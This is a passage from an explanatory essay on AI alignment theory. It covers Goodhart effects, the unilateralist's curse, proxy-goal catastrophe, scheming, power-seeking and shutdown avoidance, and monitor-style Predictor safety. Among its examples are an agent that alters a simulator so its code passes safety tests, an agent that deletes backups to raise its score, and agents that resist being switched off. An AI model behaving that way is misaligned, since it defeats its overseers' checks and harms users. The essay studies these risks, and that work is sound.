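Picking the option that looks best does more damage when some estimates are much noisier than others. titotal simulated a choice among 30 charities that were equally good on average. Estimates for the 15 "grounded" charities had errors of 50 lives, and estimates for the 15 "speculative" ones had errors of 200. The highest estimate belonged to a speculative charity 93% of the time, and most of those choices were wrong. Always choosing the best-looking grounded charity saved nearly twice as many lives as choosing the highest estimate overall. Shrinkage, which multiplied grounded estimates by 0.8 and speculative ones by 0.2, did best. After it was applied, the highest estimate belonged to a grounded charity 90% of the time.

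The disk-space agent could easily make the same mistake. If it has opened some folders and guessed at the rest from their names, its guesses will vary more than its judgments of the folders it opened, so the folder that looks safest to delete will probably be one it hasn't opened.

Even when every error comes from the same distribution, a few can be enormous if that distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. An error of ten standard deviations almost never happens under a normal distribution, which is light-tailed, but it happens occasionally under a heavy-tailed one. An agent that searches through enough actions will then find one with an error that large.

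*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models how this affects the choice. An action's score is its true value plus an independent error, and the agent accepts only actions that score above a threshold. The table shows what happens as the threshold rises if true values are standard normal. The heavy-tailed errors follow Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom.

| Score of at least | Average true value, standard normal errors | Average true value, heavy-tailed errors |
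|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

With normal errors, an action that scores 10 most likely has a true value of about 5 and an error of about 5. With heavy-tailed errors, an error of about 10 is much more likely than a true value of 5, so a score of 10 is hardly evidence that the action is good. Mild selection still helps, since an action picked at random is worth zero on average. But as selection gets stronger, the chosen action's score keeps rising while its true value falls back towards zero on average.

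Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are heavy-tailed enough compared with the true values, the average true value of the accepted actions returns to the average for all actions. If the errors have very light tails and the true values have no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted actions grows without bound instead.

An agent that knew how its errors were distributed could correct for them when choosing an action. In the table's heavy-tailed case, actions that score exactly 3 have a true value of about 1.0 on average, and actions that score exactly 10 have a true value of about 0.4. The agent should therefore prefer the action that scores 3 and treat the score of 10 as mostly error. Multiplying every score by the same α would not change the agent's choice, because the 10 would still rank highest.

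Falling back to the average is a loss whenever the average is worse than the baseline. In the earlier example of deletions with a mean of −3, those that score at least 7 are worth −2.7 on average if the errors are heavy-tailed, but 2.1 if they are normal. Marklund and colleagues' orthogonal value, the value of events unrelated to what people want, is similarly far below the baseline in a world that people have arranged. If an agent used a score with heavy-tailed errors to pick only the very highest-scoring of many arbitrary changes to such a world, it would do nearly as much harm as an agent that picked changes at random.

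Kwa and colleagues were mainly interested in language models, for which the average is less alarming. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. To limit the effect of the reward model's errors, they usually penalise the language model for departing from its earlier behaviour. The standard measure of this departure is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two versions give every answer the same probability. If training fails in the way the theorems describe, the model ends up no more useful than it was before training, but users may be no worse off.

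The penalty doesn't prevent this if the errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the scores follow the same *t* distribution as before and vary only because of errors. About one answer in a billion then scores above 1,000. A model that gives such answers 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as it used to, raises its average score by at least 10. The KL divergence is only about 0.15, because the change affects so few answers. With normally distributed scores, a divergence of 0.15 could raise the average by no more than about 0.55. The model can get the same increase with a penalty arbitrarily close to zero by using even rarer and more extreme answers.

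Kwa and colleagues examined two small open reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to see whether their scores had heavy tails. The larger model's scores for 16,000 passages written by a chatbot were close to normally distributed, and so were the smaller model's scores for random text. The larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous. They also searched for text that the larger model overrated. Producing the best example from that search 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of more than 13.

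This is evidence that the errors in these two models have light tails, but it is mild because the tests measured scores, which combine true value and error, and the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts. A result for two small models also gives little assurance about rewards from other sources, such as trading profits, which are known to be heavy-tailed.

Light tails aren't enough if the errors depend on the true values. Other researchers had found that training too hard against a reward model makes answers worse, which light-tailed, independent errors can't explain. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors aren't independent. They give an example in which a scorer judges very good and very bad actions perfectly but makes large random errors about middling ones, whose true values lie between −1 and 1. An extremely high score then almost always belongs to a middling action, whose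 true value is at most 1. A goal that leaves out something people care about can create a worse dependence, in which the highest-scoring actions tend to do the most harm.

Developers can cap the score so that no single error counts for much, but a cap also hides real extremes. If the score for a deletion can't go below −10, the agent will treat the loss of twenty years of photographs as no worse than the loss of a week's work. Developers can also weaken the selection, as in quantilizers, which are agents that choose at random from the better-looking actions.

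### Several agents and one action

Selection can also happen when nobody compares actions. Suppose five agents look after a shared drive, and any of them can delete a certain folder. The true value of deleting it is −1. Each agent estimates that value with an independent standard normal error and deletes the folder if its estimate is above zero. Each agent has a 16% chance of making this mistake. The chance that all five avoid it is 0.84⁵, or 42%, so the chance that the folder is deleted is 58%. With ten agents, it is 82%.

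Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. The agents in their model are unbiased and want what is best for everyone, but the most optimistic one decides for the whole group. They give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many others could have done so but hadn't. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

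One remedy is for each agent to ask what the action would be worth if every other agent had decided against it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, when true values and errors are both standard normal, each of two agents should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1. With four agents, this cuts the chance that at least one carries out an action whose true value is −1 from 50% to 9%. The agents don't need to communicate, but each has to know roughly how many others there are.

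Agents that can communicate do better. The five delete the folder with probability 3% if they follow a majority vote, and 1% if they act on the average of their estimates. Requiring all five to agree would be even safer for this folder, but it can also block worthwhile deletions. If a deletion is truly worth +1, at least one agent will block it with probability 58%.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who acted without general consent have mostly done good. Bostrom and colleagues had already raised this worry, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought this would do more harm than good. They replied that the successes may be more memorable, or that the curse may have offset an excessive deference to authority. The model also allows for a good record overall, because a few unilateral actions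 with enormous benefits, as in the rare-windfall case, can outweigh a much larger number of failures. This gives little reason to delete files from the shared drive, where a deletion can free only a limited amount of space but can destroy something irreplaceable.

AI agents are often copies of one model, and copies may make the same mistakes. If all five share exactly the same error, either all of them favour the deletion or none does, and the chance that the folder disappears is the same as for one agent. But a vote no longer helps either:

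| How much of the error the five agents share | Folder disappears if any agent can delete it | Folder disappears if the majority decides |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 3% |
| Half of its variance | 41% | 11% |
| All of it | 16% | 16% |

Whether copies of a model share an error depends on where the error comes from. If a model acquired a mistaken belief in training, such as that folders without references are junk, every copy will have it. Errors that come from what each copy happened to see, such as a search that timed out, can be independent.

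*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013, working paper) describes a remedy for the second kind that suits copies well. Identical agents that can't communicate have to follow the same strategy, but that strategy can involve chance. In the paper's example, each agent sees a green light if its own information favours acting, and the light is right 75% of the time. If the action is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, five agents that always act on a green light gain 0.12 on average. If each acts on a green light only 43% of the time, they gain 0.21. More agents see a green light for a good action than for a bad one, so somebody is still likely to carry out the good action. If all five agents saw the same light, acting on it less often would only lower the average gain.

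Shared errors also make losses happen together when each copy works on a different computer. Suppose a thousand copies each find a folder of the same kind, and each deletion is truly worth −1. With independent errors, about 160 copies delete their folders. With a fully shared error, there is a 16% chance that all thousand do and an 84% chance that none does. The average loss is the same, but when all the copies delete their folders, none disagrees, so comparing their judgements gives no warning. To find the mistake, the agents would have to open a folder or ask its owner.

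## Why can a capable agent with a slightly wrong goal do more harm than a random one?

An agent acting at random would probably do little harm. If someone sends random signals to a robot's motors, the robot falls over and stays there, and an agent that typed random characters into the woman's computer would mostly get error messages. A random arrangement of the world would be terrible for people, because it would undo nearly everything they have arranged, but random actions are unlikely to produce one.

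Random actions hardly ever lead to a random state of the world, because getting from the present state to an arbitrary different one takes many steps that all push the same way. Usually only a capable agent can manage that.

In the earlier example from Fisher's model, a thousand random steps of length 0.02 raised a system's expected squared distance from its optimum only from 1 to 1.4. If an agent instead takes all thousand steps in a single direction, chosen without regard to the optimum, the system moves 20 units and the expected squared distance rises to 401.

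### Random actions and random goals

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, distinguish between an uninformed policy and an uninformed reward function. Neither contains any information about the environment or what people want. An uninformed policy is a way of acting, and their example is a robot controlled by an untrained neural network. An uninformed reward function is a way of scoring outcomes, such as an untrained network that turns camera images into scores.

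An agent that optimises an uninformed reward function uses its knowledge of its environment to get the highest score it can. A superintelligent robot with such a reward function would rearrange the world until its camera images scored as highly as possible, and the result might look nothing like the world people live in.

The paper defines two reference values, which play much the same roles as the baseline and orthogonal values described earlier. The "contemporary value" is the best average result that an uninformed policy can achieve, and the "primordial value" is the best average result of optimising an uninformed reward function. A catastrophe is any performance below a threshold between these two values.

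An agent with an arbitrary goal is not malicious. In their work on defining catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues compare such an agent to people who cut down a rainforest. Losing the forest is a catastrophe for the animals, but the animals would be much worse off if the people had set out to torture them.

The paper's main example is an AI agent that maintains the software for a power grid. An agent acting at random would rarely write a change that its colleagues accepted. Suppose instead that the agent is very capable and is scored on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because the grid shuts itself down when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Its score improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises.

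Wanting fewer outages is sensible, so this goal is only slightly wrong. The power company could forbid both tricks once it knew about them, but it couldn't list every trick in advance.

### When one command is enough

Marklund and colleagues assume, rather than show, that random behaviour is harmless. The simplest version of their model only requires that a random policy is more likely to be safe than a random outcome. Whether this holds for an AI agent depends on the options it chooses from at random.

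Suppose a command that deletes everything in a folder is eight characters long. An agent that picks eight characters at random from the 95 on a standard keyboard will type that command about once in 6.6 quadrillion attempts. If the agent instead picks at random from 50 database tools, one of which deletes the database, it has a 64% chance of deleting the database within 50 steps.

The second agent is no more skilled than the first. The engineers who built the deletion tool did the difficult part by packing a coordinated change to thousands of records into one step. Agents built on language models are more like the agent with the menu, because they have learned what working commands look like. The agent that erased Davidov's family photographs needed only a mistaken belief that the folder was empty, not a badly wrong goal or much capability.

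This objection doesn't necessarily undermine the paper's formal results. The contemporary value is the value of the best uninformed policy, and "do nothing" is an uninformed policy because following it requires no knowledge. If the agent can do nothing, dangerous tools don't lower the contemporary value. The objection does undermine the broader claim that catastrophe comes from competence rather than incompetence, which is plausible for harms that take many coordinated steps but not for harms that take only one.

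An agent that deletes a database by accident usually stops there, and the company may be able to restore its records from a backup. A capable agent scored on the amount of free storage space has a reason to delete the backups as well.

### How much a safe goal must contain

Marklund and colleagues also ask how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent about people's preferences to keep it above the catastrophe threshold. Their answer covers only consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the agent brings them about, and not objectives that score the actions themselves, such as imitating what people do.

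The number of bits of information about people's preferences that the goal must contain is at least

(1/*a*) × [*t* log₂(*t*/*u*) + (1 − *t*) log₂((1 − *t*)/(1 − *u*))].

Here *t* is the catastrophe threshold and *u* is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation, on a scale where the best possible outcome is worth 1. Each outcome has some chance of being within a capable agent's reach, and *a* is the highest of these chances.

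The bound includes 1/*a* because the designer writes the goal before knowing what the agent will be able to do. The agent then picks the highest-scoring outcome it can reach. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being reachable, the agent will probably have to go about a million places down the ranking, so the outcomes that far down must be good too, not just the one at the top.

The bound can be small. If *t* is 0.5 and *u* is 0.01, the part in square brackets is about 2.3 bits. If *a* is also one in a million, the goal must contain at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than a typical phone photograph.

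Marklund and colleagues consider much larger numbers. For a coding agent, an outcome is the entire future record of requests, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one good outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of good outcomes. But the part in square brackets reaches a terabyte only if *u* is zero to trillions of decimal places. It could be that small if good futures are as rare among possible records as novels are among random strings of letters, but nobody has measured how rare they are.

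The bound also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent. An agent that learns the woman wants to keep one photograph would then learn nothing about whether she wants to keep the next. The paper has a second theorem for an agent that can generalise. This theorem sorts outcomes into groups of equal value and replaces *a* with the highest chance an agent can have of reaching a given group.

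Marklund and colleagues argue that this may not help much, because similar outcomes may all be reachable or all be unreachable. But suppose a group contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being reachable. The agent then has a 63% chance of being able to reach at least one of them, and the bound in the example falls from 2.3 million bits to about 4.

Real cases probably lie in between. "Keep every photograph" covers an enormous number of possible futures, and an agent can nearly always reach one of them. The theorems are therefore a good reason not to specify a goal as a list of good outcomes, but weak evidence that no goal an agent could learn from people would be safe. The paper leaves a fuller treatment of generalisation to future work.

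### The right amount of capability

An agent that partly optimises its score can do better than one that ignores the score or maximises it. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law. In their model, the agent starts by choosing at random among the best uninformed policies. It then multiplies each policy's probability by e^(λ × score), where λ is the optimisation pressure, and rescales, so that higher-scoring policies become more likely.

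Suppose the disk-space agent starts with a 50% chance of doing nothing, a 49.99% chance of clearing caches, and a 0.01% chance of wiping the woman's home folder. Clearing caches frees one unit of space and gives her one unit of benefit. Wiping the folder frees five units of space but does her 20 units of harm. The agent's score is the space freed.

| Optimisation pressure λ | Chance of wiping the folder | Average value to the woman |
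|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.2% | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.8% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 34% | −6.3 |
| 3 | 97% | −19 |

A little pressure helps because clearing caches is by far the most common way to free space. As the pressure grows, the agent becomes increasingly likely to choose the highest-scoring routine.

The theorem is that some proxy and some positive λ beat the best uninformed policy, however few bits the designer can supply. This requires that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out. But the theorem doesn't identify the proxy or the right λ, and a mistake could do a lot of harm. In the example, doubling the pressure from 1 to 2 turns a gain of 0.57 into a loss of 6.3.

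### A goal that leaves something out

The score in this example is harmful because it leaves out the woman's files. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gave an early mathematical account of this kind of failure. In the paper's model, people want more of each of several attributes of the world, but limited resources force them to trade one against another. The agent's score covers only some of these attributes.

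For example, let *x* be the percentage of the woman's disk that is free and *y* the percentage that holds her files, with *x* + *y* = 100. Let her satisfaction be √*x* + √*y*, so that an extra percentage point of free space or files matters less the more of it she already has. This formula fits the case where the agent deletes her least useful files first. The agent's score is *x*.

| Free space *x* | Value of free space | Value of files | Total |
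|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2.0 | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| 20% | 4.5 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| 50% | 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 90% | 9.5 | 3.2 | 12.6 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

The agent does the woman a lot of good at first. But it has no reason to stop at 50%, after which each deletion does her more harm than good, or at 96%, after which she is worse off than when she asked for help.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such an agent settles on a final state, every attribute left out of its score will be at the lowest possible level. If the woman still had any files, the agent could delete one and use the space to raise its score, so it would not yet have settled. This can happen without any hostility towards the files, because they take up a resource that the agent can use to raise its score.

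The paper's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, which all compete for users' limited attention. They score the site on revenue and engagement because these are easier to measure. Overall value rises, levels off and then falls, ending below where it started no matter which two attributes they score.

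A second theorem gives conditions under which people end up arbitrarily badly off. It requires that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The disk example doesn't meet these conditions because the woman can't have fewer than zero files, so her loss stops at 1.8 units.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a small enough improvement in the agent's score leaves people better off if the agent wastes no resources and the score covers the attributes that people currently care about most. The agent's first deletions help the woman because more free space is what she most needs when 4% of the disk is free.

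### Neth's objections

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth agrees that optimisation drives omitted attributes to their minimum, but argues that the conditions in the second theorem don't explain when this does harm. In Neth's example, people care about *x* + *y*, perhaps happiness plus beauty, and an agent maximises *x* alone. Neither attribute can fall below zero, and limited resources keep 2^*x* + 2^*y* at or below 20.

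The agent ends with *x* at about 4.25 and *y* at zero. If both attributes started at 3, total value falls from 6 to 4.25. If both started at 2, total value rises from 4 to 4.25, so people gain even though the agent has eliminated all beauty. The theorem's condition is too weak to rule this out, because it implies only that people would lose if *y* could fall low enough.

It is also too strong, because no utility function with a lower limit can satisfy it. If we add a lower limit to the utility function in Neth's example, the theorem no longer applies, but the agent still sacrifices *y* in the same way.

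Neth proposes a different condition, called Actual Balance. It requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum now, and that every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present. If this holds, full optimisation is sure to leave people worse off than they were. The disk example meets the condition because any state with no files is worth at most 10, and the woman started at 11.8.

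Actual Balance seems likely to hold wherever people have already put things in reasonable order, so it closely resembles the argument from an arranged world. But like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems, it is a claim about the long run. It doesn't specify how soon the agent becomes harmful, so it can't show that an agent that stops early will do any harm.

Neth's other objection is that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only proxies that leave attributes out, which Neth calls subset proxies. A proxy can also include every attribute but give them the wrong weights. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this case with a restaurant agent that cares about both the number of meals it serves and customer satisfaction. With the wrong weights, the agent may sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

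Whether the disk-space agent does net harm depends on how wrong its goal is. Suppose it values both free space and files, but gives free space too much weight. If the weight is three times too high, the agent frees 90% of the disk and the woman ends up at 12.6, still better off than when she started. If it is ten times too high, the agent frees 99% and she ends up at about 10.9, which is worse than where she started. The agent starts to do net harm when the weight is about five times too high, so in this example a slightly wrong goal is only a bit wasteful.

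But small errors can do much more damage in other settings. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a score that gives a large reward for the real goal and a small one for a step on the way to it. Reaching the real goal forces the agent to spend a very long time in an ordinary state, so the agent gets a higher average score by staying at the intermediate step and never pursues the real goal.

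### A goal that is wrong about one state

Cross and colleagues also study goals that match human values almost everywhere. In their model, a developer trains an agent, checks that its values are close enough to people's, and then lets it optimise the world.

They define an optimiser by how the probabilities of different states of the world change as the agent's power, *k*, increases. At zero power, the probabilities stay the same. More power never lowers the expected score. As power grows without limit, the total probability of states with scores close to the maximum approaches 1. One example is the rule from the disk-space table, which multiplies each probability by e^(*k* × score) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

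A set of values is catastrophic if optimising it eventually drives expected human value to its lowest possible level. The definition is demanding because this must happen for every optimiser and from every starting distribution that gives each state a nonzero probability.

Suppose there are finitely many states, and people rate each on a scale from 0 to 1 but give none of them a 1. The developer's test allows the agent to disagree with people about a certain fraction of the states. Cross and colleagues prove that if this fraction allows even one disagreement, a catastrophic set of values can pass the test. This is because an agent could agree with people about every state except the one they like least, and value that one at 1, which makes it the agent's favourite.

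In their example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. Both trains should go straight. Turning one causes a delay, and turning both causes a crash. The last two columns show the result of applying the exponential rule to the agent's values, starting with all four states equally likely.

| State | Human value | Agent's value | Chance at zero power | Chance at *k* = 10 |
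|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 25% | 26% |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 25% | 4% |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 25% | 0.2% |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 | 25% | 70% |

Random behaviour isn't safe here either. An agent that sets the switches at random crashes the trains a quarter of the time, and its expected human value is 0.5. At *k* = 10, an agent with people's own values would achieve 0.87, while the agent in the table achieves 0.26. At *k* = 50, the agent in the table crashes the trains more than 99% of the time.

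If people consider some states perfect, an agent with catastrophic values must be wrong about all of them as well as the worst state, or it could settle on a perfect one and do no harm. If ten states out of a thousand are perfect, its values must differ from people's on at least 11. In a continuous world, one can always add a spike narrow enough to pass the test to the agent's values at the worst state.

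Testing becomes much harder as the number of states grows. Twenty on-off switches have about a million combinations of settings, so a developer who checked a thousand combinations at random would miss a single wrong value 99.9% of the time.

A stricter test would remove the worst cases. If the agent's value for every state is within 0.05 of the human value, the state it likes best is at most 0.1 worse than the best one available. *When Is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic*, an informal account of the same research, says that such tests exist but are infeasible, because a developer would have to rule out a large error at every state.

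### Possible and probable

These theorems show that catastrophic goals can pass a test, but they don't show that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues say so, and they describe the goal with the narrow spike as "not particularly natural". In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) state a much stronger hypothesis, that virtually any goal would lead to human extinction if an agent pursued it to the extreme, but they take no position on whether it is true. The finite theorem can't settle that hypothesis because it only establishes that at least one bad goal exists.

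The probability of a crash depends on how errors arise. Suppose training gets exactly one of the four railway states wrong, each with equal probability, and replaces its value with a random number between 0 and 1. A highly capable agent then crashes the trains only if the wrong state is the crash and its new value is above 0.9, which has a 2.5% chance of happening.

Now suppose there are a million states, the best is worth 0.9 to people, and training gets a random 1% of them wrong in the same way. About 1,000 states will have mistaken values above 0.9, and the agent's favourite state is almost certain to be one of these. Because the errors are random, that favourite could be any of the million states. A highly capable agent whose goal is right about 99% of states would therefore do no better, on average, than one whose goal had nothing to do with what people want. It would probably not reach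 the worst possible state, but it would reach one picked at random from all the possible states, and an agent that merely acts at random rarely gets to such a state.

That result assumes that the errors are independent across states. A trained system may make similar errors about similar states, so its favourite state might be one that people also like. Cross and colleagues suggest a prior that favours simple goals, since there is evidence that machine learning does too. But how simple a goal is depends on the programming language used to describe it, and they note that the choice of language can make the probability of catastrophe as high or as low as one likes.

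## Can ignorance priors predict what a trained system will do?

A developer who has trained the disk-space agent knows how it behaved in training, but not how it will behave on computers unlike those it trained on. Suppose it never deleted a photograph in training. It may have learned to protect whatever its users value, to leave image files alone, to leave alone anything a tester might check, or to free as much space as it can without getting a bad score. All four goals fit its behavior in training, but they lead to different actions when the agent finds a folder of old letters that nobody is checking.

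The counting argument is that many goals are compatible with good behaviour in training and very few of them are what the developer intended, so a trained system probably has some other goal.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the word "probably" relies on the principle of indifference. Training starts from a network with random weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce the network's errors. This process reaches some solutions far more readily than others, so the possible goals aren't equally likely.

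An ignorance prior that gives equal probability to every way of fitting the training data would predict that neural networks never learn anything general. Suppose a network has to label folders as needed or junk, using 20 yes-or-no facts about each one. There are about a million combinations of facts, and 2^1,048,576 ways to label them all. After training on 1,000 combinations, 2^1,047,576 labellings still fit the data, and nearly all of these get about half of the remaining combinations wrong. If training picked one of these labellings at random, the network would do no better than a coin toss on any combination it hadn't met, but trained networks routinely do much better.

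This refutes one way of counting, but there are others. Many different settings of a network's weights can produce the same labelling, and some labellings come from far more settings than others. One could therefore count weight settings instead of labellings or goals, and ask what share of the settings that fit the training data lead to a harmful goal. We can't work out that share from the overfitting example.

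Joe Carlsmith had already proposed a weaker argument in *Scheming AIs* (2023). He uses "schemer" to mean a system that behaves well in training in order to gain power later. His "hazy" counting argument is that training seems to have many ways to produce a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a good reason to think training will avoid it. This argument doesn't require a uniform prior over goals, but it also doesn't produce a specific probability. Similarly, before anyone had trained a large network, the huge number of labellings that fit the data would have justified testing whether networks merely memorise, but would have been weak evidence that they do.

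### Reassigning the outcomes

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) count goals without assuming that all are equally probable. They start from any probability distribution over goals and consider what happens when they swap the outcomes.

Suppose an agent can accept being shut down, which leads to outcome A, or stay on and then settle into either B or C. It is patient enough to care only about where it ends up. Its designers are 90% sure that it likes A best and 10% sure that it likes B best, so they expect it to accept shutdown. There are six ways to reassign those probabilities, and the designers' own belief is in the first row:

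| Chance that A is best | Chance that B is best | Chance that C is best | Choice more likely to be best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0% | Shut down |
| 90% | 0% | 10% | Shut down |
| 10% | 90% | 0% | Stay on |
| 0% | 90% | 10% | Stay on |
| 10% | 0% | 90% | Stay on |
| 0% | 10% | 90% | Stay on |

Staying on wins in four of the six versions. It would have won in at least as many versions as shutting down, whatever the designers had believed at the start. If staying on led to 99 outcomes instead of two, shutting down could win in at most 1% of versions.

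The general theorem compares two actions that lead to separate sets of futures, each reachable only through that action. If the first set contains a relabelled copy of the second, the first action is more likely to be optimal in at least as many versions as the second is. Turner and colleagues also define an agent's power in a state as roughly the value of the best result it could get from there, averaged over its possible goals. If A, B and C are worth 1, 2 and 3 in a random order, an agent that has shut down has a power of 2, while one that has stayed on has about 2.67.

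They infer that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them. They also conjecture that agents that care enough about the future would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

### From most versions to an actual agent

The agents in the table's six rows are not equally likely. Thorstad (2026) makes this point in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* with an example about himself. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him eager to rob her, but the way he learned his values could not easily have produced that swap. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of ways to reassign his values that would make him a criminal, but it doesn't make him much more dangerous.

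This seems right, and a rough calculation supports it. Picking out the one-third of versions that favour shutdown takes about 1.6 bits of information, and picking out one version in a million takes about 20. Training data contain vastly more than 20 bits about what people want, so the size of the majority is not much of an obstacle in itself. The outcome depends on whether training puts that information into the agent's goal or only into its knowledge of what testers reward, and the theorems don't cover this.

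Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how one describes shutdown. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If three such states replaced A in the three-outcome example, three of the five outcomes would be on the shutdown side, and an agent's favourite outcome would fall there in 60% of versions.

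If adding dreams really changed how agents behave, developers could remove the danger by adding them. It is more plausible that a sophisticated agent would treat all the dreams as equivalent, which would make counting states a poor way to predict its choices. The same problem weakens the original count, because an agent might be just as indifferent between many of the futures it could reach by staying on.

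Thorstad also objects that the theorems support a weaker claim than the one people use them to defend. Power may help an agent achieve many goals without the agent pursuing it, and an agent may pursue some power without permanently disempowering humanity. He says that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Power in Turner and colleagues' sense is just as useful to an agent whose goal is to benefit humanity or save the whales.

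J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* reaches a similar conclusion. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds that superintelligent agents may tend to favour keeping their options open, but argues that disempowering people might close options off, for instance by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. An agent can also prefer to keep an option without making it as certain as possible that the option will remain. Gallow concludes that showing that agents will seek power in a harmful way requires further assumptions about what the agents are like and what they want.

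Thorstad thinks that what we know about current systems is evidence against catastrophe. He accepts that training produces wrong goals. For example, a simple agent rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see them. But he argues that systems trained on most of human knowledge are less likely to make such mistakes. When he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if its only goal were to cure cancer quickly, it refused on moral grounds. The refusal is good evidence that the model knows what people would object to, but weak evidence about what it would do as an agent, because a scheming model would give the same answer.

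### A count that favours safety

Counting can also support the opposite conclusion. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) worry that current training gives AI systems goals nobody specified, and they cite reports of models deceiving people and resisting shutdown before a task was complete. They propose training a Predictor that only estimates how probable statements are. Separate code acts on the estimates. For example, it might block a chatbot's message if the Predictor estimates that sending it, rather than withholding it, would raise the probability of a specified harm by too much.

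Training pushes the Predictor towards the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a fixed prior and a fixed set of data. To keep the Predictor from imitating people, developers would record most text as somebody's claim. For example, "The previous owner wrote that this folder is junk" can be true even if the folder is full of photographs, so the Predictor has to estimate separately whether the folder is junk.

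A partly trained Predictor will differ from the posterior in many ways. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it would raise the probability of the specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with a system that never answers. They consider only harms that take many steps. To cause one, a Predictor would have to underestimate the danger repeatedly, in ways that fit together.

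In their example, a chatbot could seriously damage the mental health of 100 users, but only if the Predictor wrongly approved about 100 critical messages to each of them. If 1% of Predictors make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They include this calculation only to give a sense of scale, and their theorem doesn't assume independence.

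The theorem sorts Predictors into narrow bands according to their loss, which measures how far they are from the posterior. Let *R* be the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band, weighting each Predictor by its probability under random initialisation, before training. Let *C* be the most by which training multiplies that fraction in any band. At every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

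If *R* is one in a trillion and *C* is 1,000, for example, the probability is at most one in a billion. The inequality follows almost immediately from the definitions, so the argument depends on whether *R* and *C* are small.

The case for a small *R* uses the same geometry as Fisher's random step. If a Predictor's errors are like an arrow pointing in a random direction in 1,000 dimensions, and 10 of those dimensions matter for the harm, then those 10 account on average for 1% of the arrow's squared length. If the Predictor is dangerous only when they account for at least 10%, the chance that it is dangerous is below one in 10^31, by a formula in the paper's appendix.

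But a network's errors may not point in random directions. If they varied in only 20 dimensions, including the 10 that matter, those 10 would account on average for half of the errors' squared length, and nearly every Predictor would be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and call the smallness of *R* a conjecture that they have argued for but not established. Finding many dangerous Predictors in one band would refute the conjecture, but failing to find any would not confirm it.

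The chatbot example shows how easily errors can share a cause. A Predictor might give every statement a probability of 50%, and networks can start out close to doing this. It would then estimate the same chance of harm whether or not the chatbot sends a message. With any threshold above zero, the separate code would let every message through, so a single fault would cause all 10,000 mistakes.

Because *R* is the fraction in the worst band, one bad band can make the simple bound useless. The appendix also gives a finer bound that weights each band by how likely training is to be in it. The paper requires training to include questions about harm, so a Predictor with this fault should have a high loss and become less likely as training goes on, which makes the objection stronger early in training than late.

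### Training that ignores consequences

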